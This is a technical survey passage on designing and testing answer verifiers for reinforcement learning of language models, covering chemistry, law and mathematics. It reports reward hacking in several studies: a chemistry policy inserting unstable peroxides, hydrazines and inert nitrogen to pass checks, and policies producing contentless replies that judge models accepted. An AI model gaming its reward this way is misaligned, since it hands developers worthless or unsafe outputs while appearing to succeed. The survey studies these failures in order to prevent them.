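Chemistry has good normalisers. Ethanal can be written in SMILES as CC=O or O=CC, depending on the starting atom, and free software such as RDKit converts both to the same canonical string. Ethylene oxide has the same molecular formula but a different canonical string.

Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, trained ether0, a 24-billion-parameter model from the research organisation FutureHouse. They wrote 640,730 questions across 18 tasks, all with a molecule or a reaction as the answer. The model had to answer in SMILES, so the verifier never had to recognise common names. For tasks with one right molecule, such as predicting the main product of a reaction, the verifier canonicalised both answers and compared the strings. The canonical form preserved the arrangement of atoms in space, so mirror-image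 molecules counted as different answers.

This strict check was good enough for training. On reaction prediction, ether0 reached 70% accuracy after about 46,000 training examples. Molecular Transformer, a specialised model trained on nearly 480,000 reactions, scored 64.1% on the same test.

Other tasks used coarser classes on purpose. In one, the model must propose the structure of a molecule found in an organism, given its formula and some background. That information seldom determines the structure, so Narayanan and colleagues accepted any molecule whose similarity to the true one was at least 0.7. They measured similarity as the number of structural features that two molecules share, divided by the number found in either. In another task, the model must propose any molecule with a given formula. *ether0* (Narayanan, Braza and colleagues, 2025), the announcement of the model, gives an example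 with the formula C27H37N3O4. The formula comes from a real molecule, but the verifier checks only that the proposed molecule has the right atoms and is plausible. In this task *N* returns the formula, so all molecules with the right atoms fall into one class.

The plausibility check became necessary because the class contains many absurd molecules. Narayanan and colleagues first tried handwritten rules, machine-learning models and a standard score for drug-likeness. The policy got around these by inserting peroxides, which contain two linked oxygen atoms, to reach the required number of oxygens. In a task about making molecules more soluble, it added hydrazines, which contain two linked nitrogens. Both groups are often unstable or toxic. Andrew White, one of the project's leaders, described more exploits in an interview with the technology podcast Latent Space, including one in which the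 model added nitrogen gas to its reactions. Nitrogen is easy to buy but takes no part in the reactions, and the model apparently added it to satisfy a rule about purchasable ingredients.

Narayanan and colleagues closed these gaps by checking answers against lists of what exists. They took molecules that chemists had made, cut them into rings and small groups of neighbouring atoms, and stored the pieces in a Bloom filter, a compact structure for checking whether an item is on a long list. A proposed molecule passes only if all its pieces are on the list. For synthesis tasks, a similar filter holds the purchasable ingredients. These checks make the classes finer, but the fragment check also rejects a sound molecule that contains a new ring.

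Even then, the policy used nitro groups more often than a chemist designing a drug would like. These molecules satisfied the question, so rejecting them would have been a false negative. In the last 50 training steps, Narayanan and colleagues gave an extra point to correct answers that avoided nitro groups and several other undesirable features. The question did not mention those preferences, so the extra point corrected a misspecification, not a faulty normaliser.

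### Citations, charges and prison terms

A program can also standardise parts of legal answers. "Article 264 of the Criminal Law" and "Criminal Law, art. 264" reduce to the same law and article number. The program has to keep any suffix, because in China's Criminal Law Article 133 covers causing a serious traffic accident and Article 133-1 covers dangerous driving. Charges also have variant names. *LegalEvolver* (2026), which trains a model to predict criminal judgments, maps the charges in two Chinese datasets to 201 standard categories.

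A case can involve several articles, so exact matching of the whole list would be harsh. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, use a soft reward. If *A* is the set of articles in the real judgment and *Â* is the set that the policy cites, the reward is

$$R_{\text{article}} = \frac{|\hat{A} \cap A|}{|\hat{A}|} \times \frac{|\hat{A} \cap A|}{|A|}$$

The first fraction is precision, the share of cited articles that are right, and the second is recall, the share of right articles that the policy cites. Suppose the judgment rests on Article 264 (theft) and Article 266 (fraud). Citing only Article 264 scores 1 × ½, or 0.5. Citing both along with eight irrelevant articles scores 0.2 × 1, or 0.2. A verifier that checked only whether the right articles appeared would give the second answer the full reward, which would encourage the policy to list everything. The formula removes that incentive.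 Kang and colleagues score charges the same way.

For prison terms, they use a reward that falls as the relative error grows:

$$R_{\text{sentence}} = \exp\left(-\xi\,\frac{|\hat{S} - S|}{S}\right)$$

Here *S* is the actual term, *Ŝ* is the predicted one, and ξ sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. With ξ = 1, predicting 30 months when the actual term is 36 gives a reward of 0.85, while predicting 12 months when it is 6 gives 0.37. Both predictions are off by six months, but the second error is much larger relative to the actual term.

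Dividing by the actual term also favours low guesses when the policy is uncertain. Suppose the facts make terms of 12 and 36 months equally likely. With ξ = 1, a policy that always predicts 12 earns an average reward of 0.76, compared with 0.57 for always predicting 36 and 0.54 for predicting the midpoint. Kang and colleagues also reward terms that are typical for the predicted charge, which may offset some of this bias. The formula requires a number, so life imprisonment and death sentences have to be treated separately.

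The stored prison term is one judge's decision. *RLJP* (2025) found prison terms harder to predict than articles of law or charges, possibly because sentencing involves more factors and more personal judgment. Accepting answers within a tolerance of the stored term only roughly approximates the range that other judges would have considered reasonable.

None of these formulas checks whether the cited article supports the charge, so Kang and colleagues add rewards for completing four steps of legal reasoning and for consistency between those steps. In a blind study of 800 cases, these rough statistical measures correlated at 0.64 to 0.72 with three legal experts' ratings of the reasoning. That correlation is substantial, but badly reasoned answers can still score well, and Kang and colleagues say that the rewards don't capture why particular facts satisfy a statute.

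### How often rules reject right answers

The best measurements come from mathematics, where normalisers have been developed most. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or changing the typesetting code, so any rejection is a false negative. The four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites.

The scores in that range are not directly comparable, because Xin tested each verifier only on the kinds of rewrite it is claimed to handle. The string normaliser scores highest partly because Xin left out sets and unreduced fractions, which the normaliser always rejects. The second column below adds the excluded cases back, using the counts in the audit.

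| Verifier | Accepted, of the kinds it claims to handle | Accepted, of all 31,266 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| math-verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | 42% |
| math-verify, reading LaTeX (its default) | 79.9% | 80% |
| Cascade of string, number and algebra checks | 87.3% | 87% |
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 87% |

The two best verifiers are then tied, but they fail differently. The cascade was right about every rewrite it could process, and all its failures were crashes or parsing errors. The string normaliser always returned a result, but it was sometimes wrong. The top two rows show the same Hugging Face library with different settings, and the two configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Changing one setting may therefore change what the policy learns.

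Xin concludes that the problem is mostly untidy text rather than difficult mathematics, because spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in math-verify's default configuration. That share is high largely because the test included 15,704 rewrites that changed spaces or punctuation and only 634 involving sets. The configuration rejected about 37% of each. Stripping spaces and final full stops is easy and worth doing, but it would leave a serious problem in subjects where many answers are sets. The audit also doesn't measure how often real policies produce these variants.

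Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer more than 250,000 problems four times each, and collected 226,000 answers that a popular rule-based verifier had rejected. Two language models then marked these answers again, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) to be correct. A manual check of 200 of those 87,000 found that all but one were right.

The 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were right. To estimate the share of right answers that the verifier rejected, we need the total number of answers, which is about a million (four for each of 250,000 problems). If the verifier accepted most of the rest, it rejected roughly one right answer in ten. Huang and colleagues found a similar share for rule-based verifiers in mathematics, about 14%, but a much higher one in general science.

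The most common reason for wrongly rejecting these answers was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then by notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality. This matters for other subjects because legal and scientific answers contain far more ordinary language than mathematical ones. Xin's rewrites left the mathematics in symbols, so they could not reveal errors caused by ordinary language.

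During training on 5,000 hard problems, the rule-based verifier wrongly rejected about 20% of sampled answers. Early on, it found no right answer in 50% of the groups, while the language models found none in 35%. So about 15% of the groups contained a right answer that the policy could not learn from.

To correct wrong rejections, Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on 159,000 examples of right and wrong rejections. The rule-based verifier marks every answer first, and TinyV checks only the ones the verifier rejects. TinyV adds about 6% overhead to training. It cannot correct the verifier's false positives, and it may add some of its own. Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has reported how many it adds.

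| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.64% | 68.68% | 62.65% | 69.08% |
| MATH | 72.40% | 73.40% | 79.80% | 80.80% |
| AMC | 44.58% | 43.37% | 48.19% | 53.01% |
| Olympiad | 31.65% | 32.40% | 38.04% | 37.00% |
| Average | 51.82% | 54.46% | 57.17% | 59.97% |

Most of the improvement comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that Xu and colleagues chose because their answers are hard for rules to check. On the other three tests, the average gain is 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. Xu and colleagues also selected training problems that had produced false negatives, so the gains from a typical collection would probably be smaller. However, they marked those three tests with the old rule-based verifier, which may have rejected some correct answers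 from policies that had learned to write more freely. Repairing false negatives therefore seems to help a good deal on questions whose answers are hard for rules to check and only a little on the rest.

### Why equivalence depends on the question

A normaliser that compares only the two answers cannot always determine whether they are equivalent, because that can depend on the facts and the question. In *Lefkowitz*, the Minneapolis fur case, the would-be buyer sued the store, so "the buyer" and "the claimant" are both right answers to "Who won?" When a shop sues a customer for an unpaid bill, the buyer is the defendant, so the two phrases refer to opposing parties. Even in *Lefkowitz*, the answer to "Which party has to prove the loss?" is "the claimant", because "the buyer" identifies the right person but misstates the general rule that the claimant must prove the loss.

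Chemistry has the same problem. Ethanal and ethylene oxide are both right if the question asks for a molecule with the formula C2H4O, and only ethanal is right if it asks what the oxidation of ethanol gives. Huang and colleagues note that 0.5π and 90° are equal in a geometry problem about angles. The function therefore needs the question *q* as well, and the policy should earn the reward when

$$N(q, a) = N(q, a^*)$$

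A program can choose how to compare answers if someone has labelled each question by task. Each question in ether0 belongs to a known task, so its verifier can use canonical strings for one task, similarity for another and formulas for a third. An exam collection with hundreds of thousands of questions in dozens of subjects rarely has such labels, and a program cannot work out from the wording alone whether "the buyer" is an acceptable answer. This is the main argument for using a language model that reads the question.

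Reading the question more generously also carries a risk. *Theoria* (2026) describes a system that certifies answers to very difficult exam questions. Under strict matching with the answer key, 96 of 105 certified answers were correct. All 105 counted as correct once the graders also credited defensible answers that differed from the key in convention, extraction or interpretation. Some of those nine answers surely deserved credit, but a grader who accepts any defensible reading has few grounds for rejecting an answer, and training would reward a policy for finding such readings.

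### Testing a verifier before training

Developers can find many of these faults before training begins, at almost no cost. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, adapts fuzzing, a software testing method that feeds a program many deliberately awkward inputs. A script takes questions with known answers and alters the answers, keeping some correct and making others wrong. It then runs the verifier and a stricter version of it on every case. The developer inspects the answers that only the original verifier accepts, fixes the faults and repeats the test with new alterations.

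Ray tried this on a simple mathematics verifier that accepts the first number in a reply. It rewarded 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a marker for the final answer cut that to 28, adding a check for contradictory final answers made no further difference, and tightening the numerical tolerance removed the rest. Ray planted these faults on purpose, so the figures don't show how common they are in practice. Training could find such faults quickly, however. A search guided only by the rewards, choosing from a fixed set of reply templates, found a rewarded wrong answer within four attempts in all 100 trials.

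On 100 test replies, math-verify, a verifier that people already use, accepted all 40 right answers and 10 of the 60 wrong ones. Those ten replies contained the right value but didn't mark it as the final answer, so whether they count as wrong depends on the template. A stricter verifier built on the algebra library SymPy accepted the same 40 right answers and none of the others. The stricter verifier therefore rejected no right answers on this small set, although Ray presents the result as a trade-off between strictness and coverage.

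A good test needs right answers as well as wrong ones. Ray's replies for checking calls to software tools were all wrong, and one validator rejected all 80 simply because it could not read their format. It had no false positives, and it would have been useless as a reward. For questions outside mathematics, a developer could start with pairs like these:

| Reference answer | Should earn the reward | Should not |
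|---|---|---|
| ethanal | Acetaldehyde. | ethanol |
| 0.75 atm | 76 kPa | 0.75 kPa |
| 10,000 (a count) | 10000 | 10,001 |
| vitamin A | Vitamin A | vitamin |
| 3 April 2025 | 2025-04-03 | 4 March 2025 |
| Article 133-1 | art. 133-1 of the Criminal Law | Article 133 |
| the claimant (who has to prove the loss) | the plaintiff | the buyer |

A list like this contains only the mistakes its writer can imagine, and few people would have thought of adding nitrogen gas to a reaction. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring a verifier's errors on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training.

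## Models that judge whether an answer matches the reference

A verifier model receives the question, the reference answer and the policy's final answer, and outputs yes or no depending on whether the two answers match. Judging a match is easier than answering the question because the reference already gives the correct answer. The model only has to recognise equivalent answers, such as 4.9 newton metres of work and 4.9 joules.

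The drawback is that nobody can read the rules the model follows. A developer can find a faulty tolerance in a program by reading its code, but can find a verifier model's faults only through tests or, worse, during training.

### From a verdict to a reward

Su and colleagues give their verifier model the question, the last line of the policy's reply and the reference answer. They prompt it to output "YES" if the two answers match exactly, and "NO" if they differ or if the reply is unclear or incomplete. With a binary reward, the policy receives 1 for "YES" and 0 for "NO".

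A language model assigns a probability to every word it might write next, so the verdict holds more information than the single word. Suppose the model gives "YES" a probability of 0.72 and "NO" a probability of 0.08, and the remainder goes to irrelevant words. A soft reward keeps the balance between the two:

$$r = \frac{P(\text{YES})}{P(\text{YES}) + P(\text{NO})}$$

Here the reward is 0.72 / 0.80, or 0.9. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) had already scored answers by the probability of the word "Yes", but its model had to judge whether a solution was right without a reference answer. The paper used the score to pick the best of several solutions. Su and colleagues added the reference answer and used the score to train a policy.

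A soft reward of this kind measures the verifier's confidence that an answer matches the reference, rather than partial correctness. In the one-dollar coat example, the reference answer is "Probably yes, as an exception to the usual rule". A policy that writes "Yes" might earn 0.5, because it is unclear whether a bare "Yes" counts as an exact match. A policy that writes "No, because an advertisement is only an invitation to customers" has the general rule right but would earn almost nothing, since its answer contradicts the reference. In the spare key example, a good verifier model would also give "with a neighbour" a very low reward, because it clearly does not match "under the doormat".

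### A verifier distilled from exam answers

Su and colleagues built their verifier without human labels. They took 40,000 questions from ExamQA, the college-level collection whose wrong options they had removed, and trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on them, sampling four answers to each. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged all 160,000 answers. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reproduce those verdicts (distillation). The answers came from a policy still in training, so they included the messy replies a verifier has to judge in practice.

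The reference answers average about four words. One question asks for two safety factors of a retaining wall, and the reference answer is "2.67; 1.73". Another asks what kind of activity students are doing when they "bomb" each other with compliments, and the reference answer is "Self-awareness guidance". Few people would come up with that phrase without seeing the original options, which helps explain why even the 72-billion-parameter model answers only 22.6% of the test questions correctly.

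Before relying on the large model's verdicts, Su and colleagues compared them with those of GPT-4o and of people. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which two graders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each marks an answer correct. On the multi-subject questions, kappa between the large model and GPT-4o exceeded 0.87. On 500 answers that people also marked, the large model's verdicts matched theirs 92.9% of the time. The agreement expected by chance was about 59%, so kappa was 0.83. It was lower, at 0.73, in applied sciences, a group that includes medicine and pharmacy.

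For the main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 other questions and tested it on 6,000. They used GRPO and two simpler algorithms, REINFORCE and RLOO. REINFORCE makes each answer more likely in proportion to its reward. RLOO does the same after subtracting the average reward of the other answers in the group. The table gives the final figures, from the version that appeared at the Association for Computational Linguistics conference in July 2026.

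| Reward | REINFORCE | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, binary | 24.2% | 26.3% | 22.6% |
| 72B model, binary | 26.6% | 28.4% | 25.5% |
| 72B model, soft | 30.3% | 30.6% | 27.0% |
| Distilled 7B model, binary | 27.3% | 28.1% | 25.0% |
| Distilled 7B model, soft | 31.2% | 30.0% | 30.3% |

The untrained policy scored 15.0%, and ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers raised this to 23.1%. Under every algorithm, rewards from each verifier model led to higher scores than rule-based rewards, and the small verifier did about as well as the large one used to train it.

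In a 2025 preprint, Su and colleagues found that the gap between the distilled verifier and rule-based rewards widened with more training data. As the number of examples grew from 20,000 to 100,000, multi-subject accuracy rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the verifier but fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with rules, almost back to the untrained level. Mathematics accuracy with rules also fell, from 63.1% at 60,000 examples to 51.7% at 100,000. These runs all used binary rewards, so the difference comes from better matching, not soft scores.

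Su and colleagues conclude that rules fail on larger and more varied data. But training on more examples also takes longer, which gives a policy more time to adapt to a faulty rule. A policy can satisfy the preprint's rule by listing several candidate answers, whereas the final version describes an exact match. Neither version shows what the policies wrote as their performance declined, so we can only guess at the cause.

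### When soft rewards help

A soft reward is only as good as the score behind it. In the preprint, Su and colleagues tried one that needs no model. It divides the number of different words that the two answers share by the number that appear in either:

$$J = \frac{|W_{\text{answer}} \cap W_{\text{reference}}|}{|W_{\text{answer}} \cup W_{\text{reference}}|}$$

If the reference is "the shop must sell", the wrong answer "the shop must not sell" scores 0.8, because four of the five distinct words across the two texts appear in both. The correct answer "Yes, it must" shares only one of six and scores 0.17. Training on this score gave 20.3% with REINFORCE and 16.6% with RLOO, compared with 24.2% and 26.3% for the binary rule. Su and colleagues attribute the failure to extra words, which lower the scores of correct answers. The shop example shows a worse fault, since the wrong answer scores almost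 five times as high as the correct one.

In the final results, soft scores from a verifier model beat binary verdicts from the same model in all six comparisons, by 1.5 to 5.3 points. The preprint also tested REINFORCE++, which rescales rewards across a whole batch of questions, and there the advantage disappeared. The distilled verifier gave 29.0% with soft rewards and 29.1% with binary ones, while the large model gave 28.8% with soft rewards and 30.3% with binary ones. The final version uses GRPO instead of REINFORCE++ for these questions, so it omits the less favourable comparison, which nobody has refuted.

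Soft rewards brought no consistent gain on school mathematics. One reason is that the verifier usually assigns high confidence to its judgements there, so the soft rewards are already nearly binary. Of 3,000 soft rewards that Su and colleagues recorded on mathematics problems, 266 lay between 0.1 and 0.9 (8.9%, although the paper gives 9.8%).

The reason soft rewards help is less obvious. Su and colleagues define the binary verdict as a random draw from the verifier's probabilities. If the probability of "YES" is 0.7, the binary reward is 1 in 70% of draws, so its average is 0.7, the same as the soft reward. REINFORCE therefore pushes the policy in the same direction on average with either reward. The soft reward removes the randomness of the draw, which matters most when the probability of "YES" is near 0.5. This fits the pattern of larger gains in subjects with varied answers, but it also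 means that a soft reward makes the training signal steadier without adding new knowledge.

The verifier's scores also have to be on a sensible scale. When Su and colleagues used an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model as the verifier, without distillation, the policy scored 10.9% under REINFORCE and 0.3% under RLOO. They attribute this to underconfidence, since such a model may give a correct answer a very low probability of "YES" even when its verdict would have been right. With the same verifier, the policy scored 27.1% under GRPO. This may be because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so rewards of 0.2, 0, 0 and 0 produce the same advantages as rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO therefore corrects for a verifier whose scores are all too low by the same factor.

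The same division can also harm training. Suppose all four answers in a group are wrong and the verifier scores them 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. With binary rewards, every advantage would be zero. With soft rewards, the first answer gets an advantage of +1.73, as large as if it were the only right answer in the group. GRPO then reinforces whatever minor feature raised its score slightly. Developers could avoid this by skipping groups whose scores barely differ.

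### The marker was also the teacher

In these experiments, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was the teacher model for the distilled verifier, served as the verifier in some runs, and graded the final test. If it tends to accept vague answers, for example, the distilled verifier probably does too, and policies trained with either verifier probably learned to give such answers, which the test then counted as improvement. Policies trained with rule-based rewards could not have learned to exploit this bias. The 72B model's judgements differed from human judgements on 7.1% of answers, which is larger than most of the gaps in the table. These errors would cancel out if they affected all policies equally, but they may not.

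Tests on other benchmarks give some idea of how much of the gain is real. Su and colleagues tested the RLOO-trained policies, without further training, on five mathematics benchmarks and three general ones. The answers are mostly option letters or short mathematical results, so marking them takes less judgement. The policy trained with the distilled verifier averaged 50.6% in mathematics and 34.0% on the general tests, while the one trained with rules averaged 49.6% and 31.7%. These leads of 1.0 and 2.3 points are smaller than the 3.7-point lead on the exam questions.

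How well a verifier model compares with rules also depends on the policy. Su and colleagues write that the trends hold for DeepSeek-Math-7B, a model from a different developer, but their figures don't support this. With that policy, multi-subject accuracy was 9.8% with rules and 10.6% with soft rewards from the distilled verifier. In mathematics, accuracy was 49.3% with rules, but 40.6% with soft rewards from the distilled verifier and 23.1% with binary ones. The large verifier model gave about 49.7% in mathematics, so the problem was not with verifier models in general. The distilled verifier had been trained only on answers from a Qwen policy and may have misjudged answers written in another style.

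### A verifier that reasons before it decides

Su and colleagues' verifier outputs its verdict immediately. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *General-Reasoner*, trained one that first writes out a comparison of the policy's answer with the reference. They used a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, because the policy produces so many answers that checking each one with a large commercial model would cost too much.

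Ma and colleagues took their questions from WebInstruct, a collection of about five million items from educational sites and question forums. They went back to the original web pages and kept questions with an answer written by a person. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then selected about a million with short, checkable answers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash attempted each of these eight times. Ma and colleagues dropped the questions that Flash always got right, as too easy, and those that it always got wrong, as probably faulty. They also dropped mathematics below university level, which left about 230,000 questions in subjects from physics to finance. Dropping the questions that Flash always got wrong removes faulty ones, but it also removes any sound question that was too hard for Flash.

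The same attempts provided training data for the verifier. Ma and colleagues explain in a presentation of the work that Gemini compared each of its own answers with the reference, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict. The small model learned to produce both the reasoning and the verdict.

One of their examples asks for the partial pressures of two alcohols in a mixture, with the reference answer "30.0 torr, 26.3 torr". The policy answers in a full sentence that, unlike the reference, names the alcohol for each pressure, giving 30.0 torr for ethanol and 26.32 torr for 1-propanol. A rule-based verifier rejects this answer, but the verifier model accepts it.

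On 50,000 answers that Gemini had judged correct, the verifier model agreed with Gemini 78.7% of the time and the rules only 22.2%. The rules did worst on lists and free text. The results show how many right answers rules reject, but the test can't measure false positives, because a verifier that accepted every answer would have scored 100%. Gemini also provided the verifier's training labels, so the test partly measures how well the verifier imitates Gemini.

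Using the verifier model instead of rules had a modest effect on training. Ma and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy for 120 steps with each. The policy trained with the verifier model scored 60.1% on MMLU-Pro, against 58.1% for the one trained with rules. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the scores were 39.4% and 37.9%. The difference was 0.4 points on both SuperGPQA and mathematics. The policy trained with rules stopped improving on MMLU-Pro after about 60 steps, while the other kept improving, so a longer run might have widened the gap.

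The full method improved results in law only slightly. Over the complete training run, the 4-billion-parameter policy gained 11.2 points on MMLU-Pro overall but only 3.2 on the law questions, the smallest gain of any subject. On the law part of SuperGPQA, it rose from 29.3% to 29.4%. A verifier that recognises a right answer in any wording is of limited use here if the training questions seldom require legal reasoning, and questions with short, checkable answers may require it least.

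Ma and colleagues also made the reward depend partly on form again, by penalising correct answers whose length differs from the reference. A correct answer earns 1 point, minus 0.05 for each unit of difference, up to a maximum deduction of 0.5. A careful answer with a qualification could therefore earn half as much as a blunt one, although the verifier accepts both. The deduction discourages padding, and perhaps attempts to sway the verifier with long explanations, but it treats matching the reference's length as part of being correct.

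### Rules first, then a model

Developers can combine rules and models, which make different errors. Huang and colleagues tested three widely used rule-based verifiers on Ma and colleagues' questions, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. When the verifiers accepted an answer, it was correct at least 98% of the time. But the three accepted only 35%, 47% and 58% of the correct answers, compared with about 86% in mathematics.

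Like TinyV, their hybrid verifier applies rules first and uses a verifier model only for the answers the rules reject. This saves computing time and protects simple correct answers from a small model that might wrongly reject them.

In mathematics, Huang and colleagues paired a rule-based verifier with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that had not been trained for verification. The policy's average on six benchmarks rose from 55.0% with rules alone to 57.3%, and training took 25.7% longer. For general science, they paired the rules with Ma and colleagues' verifier instead, and the score on GPQA-Diamond rose from 41.4% to 45.0%. That test has only 198 questions, so the 3.6-point gain is about seven more right answers. An improvement is plausible because the rules had rejected many right answers, but its size is uncertain.

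As with TinyV, the model in a hybrid can add false positives, so the result depends on whether the model tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. Gupta and Joshi cite one verifier model with a false positive rate of 33.6% and a false negative rate of 16.2% on a mathematics test, and another with a false positive rate of only 2.0% but a false negative rate of 39.2%. The second is safe to combine with rules, but a hybrid that used the first would have most of that model's false positives.

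### Accurate verifiers that failed in training

Huang and colleagues next fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 verification examples to improve the second part of the hybrid. On answers the rules had rejected, its precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and its recall (the share of right answers it accepted) rose from 0.49 to 0.62.

The verifier did worse in training. Huang and colleagues checked it by having GPT-4o mark a sample of 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. After about 450 steps, the reward from the verifier suddenly climbed while GPT-4o's marks fell steeply. The policy had learned to produce replies with no mathematical content that the verifier accepted. Its best average score was 55.6%, hardly better than with rules alone, and scores collapsed at later checkpoints. On general science, the verifier's and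 GPT-4o's marks diverged after about 200 steps, and the policy's best score was 35.9%, slightly below the 36.4% it had before training.

Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes verifiers more accurate but also easier to hack. Their evidence that it makes them easier to hack is mixed, because two other fine-tuned verifiers were not hacked during training. The table compares the four verifier models, each combined with rules. Precision and recall are averages over four mathematics datasets.

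| Verifier model | Fine-tuned to verify | Writes reasoning first | Precision | Recall | Hacked in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 1.5B reasoning model | No | Yes | 0.68 | 0.49 | No |
| Huang and colleagues' own, 1.5B | Yes | Yes | 0.73 | 0.62 | Yes |
| Ma and colleagues', 1.5B | Yes | Yes | 0.90 | 0.86 | No |
| xVerify, 3B | Yes | No | 0.90 | 0.78 | No |

The two most accurate verifiers withstood hacking, so the table gives no reason to think that accuracy makes a verifier easier to hack. But it shows that a verifier can become more accurate on ordinary answers and still be hackable. The training data may matter more than accuracy. Huang and colleagues trained their verifier on a competent model's answers to 1,000 questions, so the data probably included few replies with no content.

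Surviving one training run is also weak evidence that a verifier is robust. Huang and colleagues tested the verifiers directly with several kinds of worthless answer. For some kinds, the ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model accepted more than a fifth of the answers, and Ma and colleagues' verifier accepted up to 28.5%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policies in their experiments were too weak to find these faults, but a stronger policy might find them.

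xVerify, which outputs a verdict with no reasoning, accepted almost none of the worthless answers. In training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Huang and colleagues argue that written reasoning gives a policy something to steer, and they recommend verifiers that answer directly. The gap in the direct tests is large enough to take seriously, though xVerify also differs from the other models in its training data and its makers, so the format may not deserve all the credit.

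### Answers with no content

A much larger verifier failed in the same way. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a run in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct provided the rewards. The policy's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and no longer answered the questions, yet the verifier kept accepting them.

Zhao and colleagues then gave various models ten content-free answers, along with real questions and reference answers. On Su and colleagues' exam questions, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted these answers 51.4% of the time on average, and GPT-4o accepted them 10.4% of the time. Ma and colleagues' verifier averaged 4.6%, but on a mathematics dataset it accepted one of the ten answers 66.8% of the time. Su and colleagues' distilled verifier averaged 0.1% on its own subject matter and reached 11.5% on another dataset.

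The model that marked Su and colleagues' exam test accepts about half of all empty answers to the same questions, at least with the prompt that Zhao and colleagues used. If a policy had begun to collapse, its test score would have risen. Nothing suggests that this happened, since accuracies near 30% are not what we would expect from a marker that had stopped discriminating, but the test could not have ruled it out. The distilled verifier is far harder to fool than its teacher. It seems to have learned to recognise non-answers by training on a policy's own untidy answers, labelled with the right verdicts.

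Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each, which introduces the solution without reaching a result. They labelled all of these as wrong and added them to Su and colleagues' 160,000 examples. A 7-billion-parameter verifier trained on the combined set accepted almost no empty answers. On the collection where Su and colleagues' verifier had accepted up to 11.5% of them, the new one accepted at most 2.9%. It had not become too strict, since its kappa with human markers was 0.90. None of the ten test answers appeared in the training data, so the verifier had learned more than a list of replies to reject.

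All these results are offline, on answers that Zhao and colleagues chose in advance. Training reinforces whatever the current verifier still accepts, which could be something outside the ten. The tested models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may have other weaknesses. Comparing the verifier with an independent marker at each checkpoint, as Huang and colleagues did, is a useful second defence because nobody has to guess the exploit beforehand. It works only if the marker does not share the verifier's faults.

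Asking the verifier to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, did not reliably protect it and sometimes made matters worse. Larger models were often easier to fool, although Huang and colleagues found the opposite tendency in their tests. Removing the question from the prompt helped a good deal, but the reason for using a model is that it can judge the answer in light of the question. Without the question, the verifier cannot determine whether "the buyer" is an acceptable answer when the reference is "the claimant". A developer might leave the question out for answers such as chemical names, whose meaning rarely depends on it, and keep it for legal answers.

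### Verifier models in a developer's own training

The Chinese company StepFun used verifier models to train *Step 3.5 Flash*, a released model with 196 billion parameters. According to its technical report (2026), rule-based verifiers mark logic puzzles, programming tasks and instructions with testable constraints, while verifier models mark science, technology, engineering and mathematics. In a trial of 450 training steps on an internal model, verifier models in these subjects gave results 2.0% better on average than math-verify. Ma and colleagues and Huang and colleagues found similar gains with much smaller policies.

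How much a stronger verifier helps depends on the answers in the training data. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports an experiment with a 4-billion-parameter policy, two sets of questions and three verifiers: math-verify, Ma and colleagues' small model and the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. The choice of verifier made little difference for the first set, which came mainly from mathematics competitions and had many plain numbers as answers. The second set asked for more complicated mathematical objects, and a strong verifier model became important.

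StepFun also limits what its verifier models have to judge. According to *Step 3.5 Flash*, the scientific training data contains only unambiguous questions with a single determinable solution. The verifier model can then accept that solution however the policy words it.

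## Rewards that need no separate verifier

Verifier models use memory and computing time, and a policy can learn to exploit their errors. Several methods drop the verifier and compute the reward from the policy itself. VeriFree, RLPR and JEPO keep the reference answer and measure the probability the policy assigns to it. Soft-SVeRL and majority voting use no reference answer, so the policy also supplies the standard of correctness.

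### The probability of the reference answer

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced VeriFree in *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers*. The policy reasons about a question as usual, and a program then replaces its final answer with the reference answer. The reward is the probability that the policy assigns to the reference answer after that reasoning. Computing it takes one pass through the network, because the policy does not have to generate any more text.

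If only one string counts as right, this reward equals exact matching on average. Let *q* be the question, *z* the reasoning, *a* the policy's answer, *a*\* the reference answer and π the probability that the policy assigns. For a given piece of reasoning, the average reward from exact matching is

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid q, z)\,\mathbf{1}[a = a^*] = \pi(a^* \mid q, z)$$

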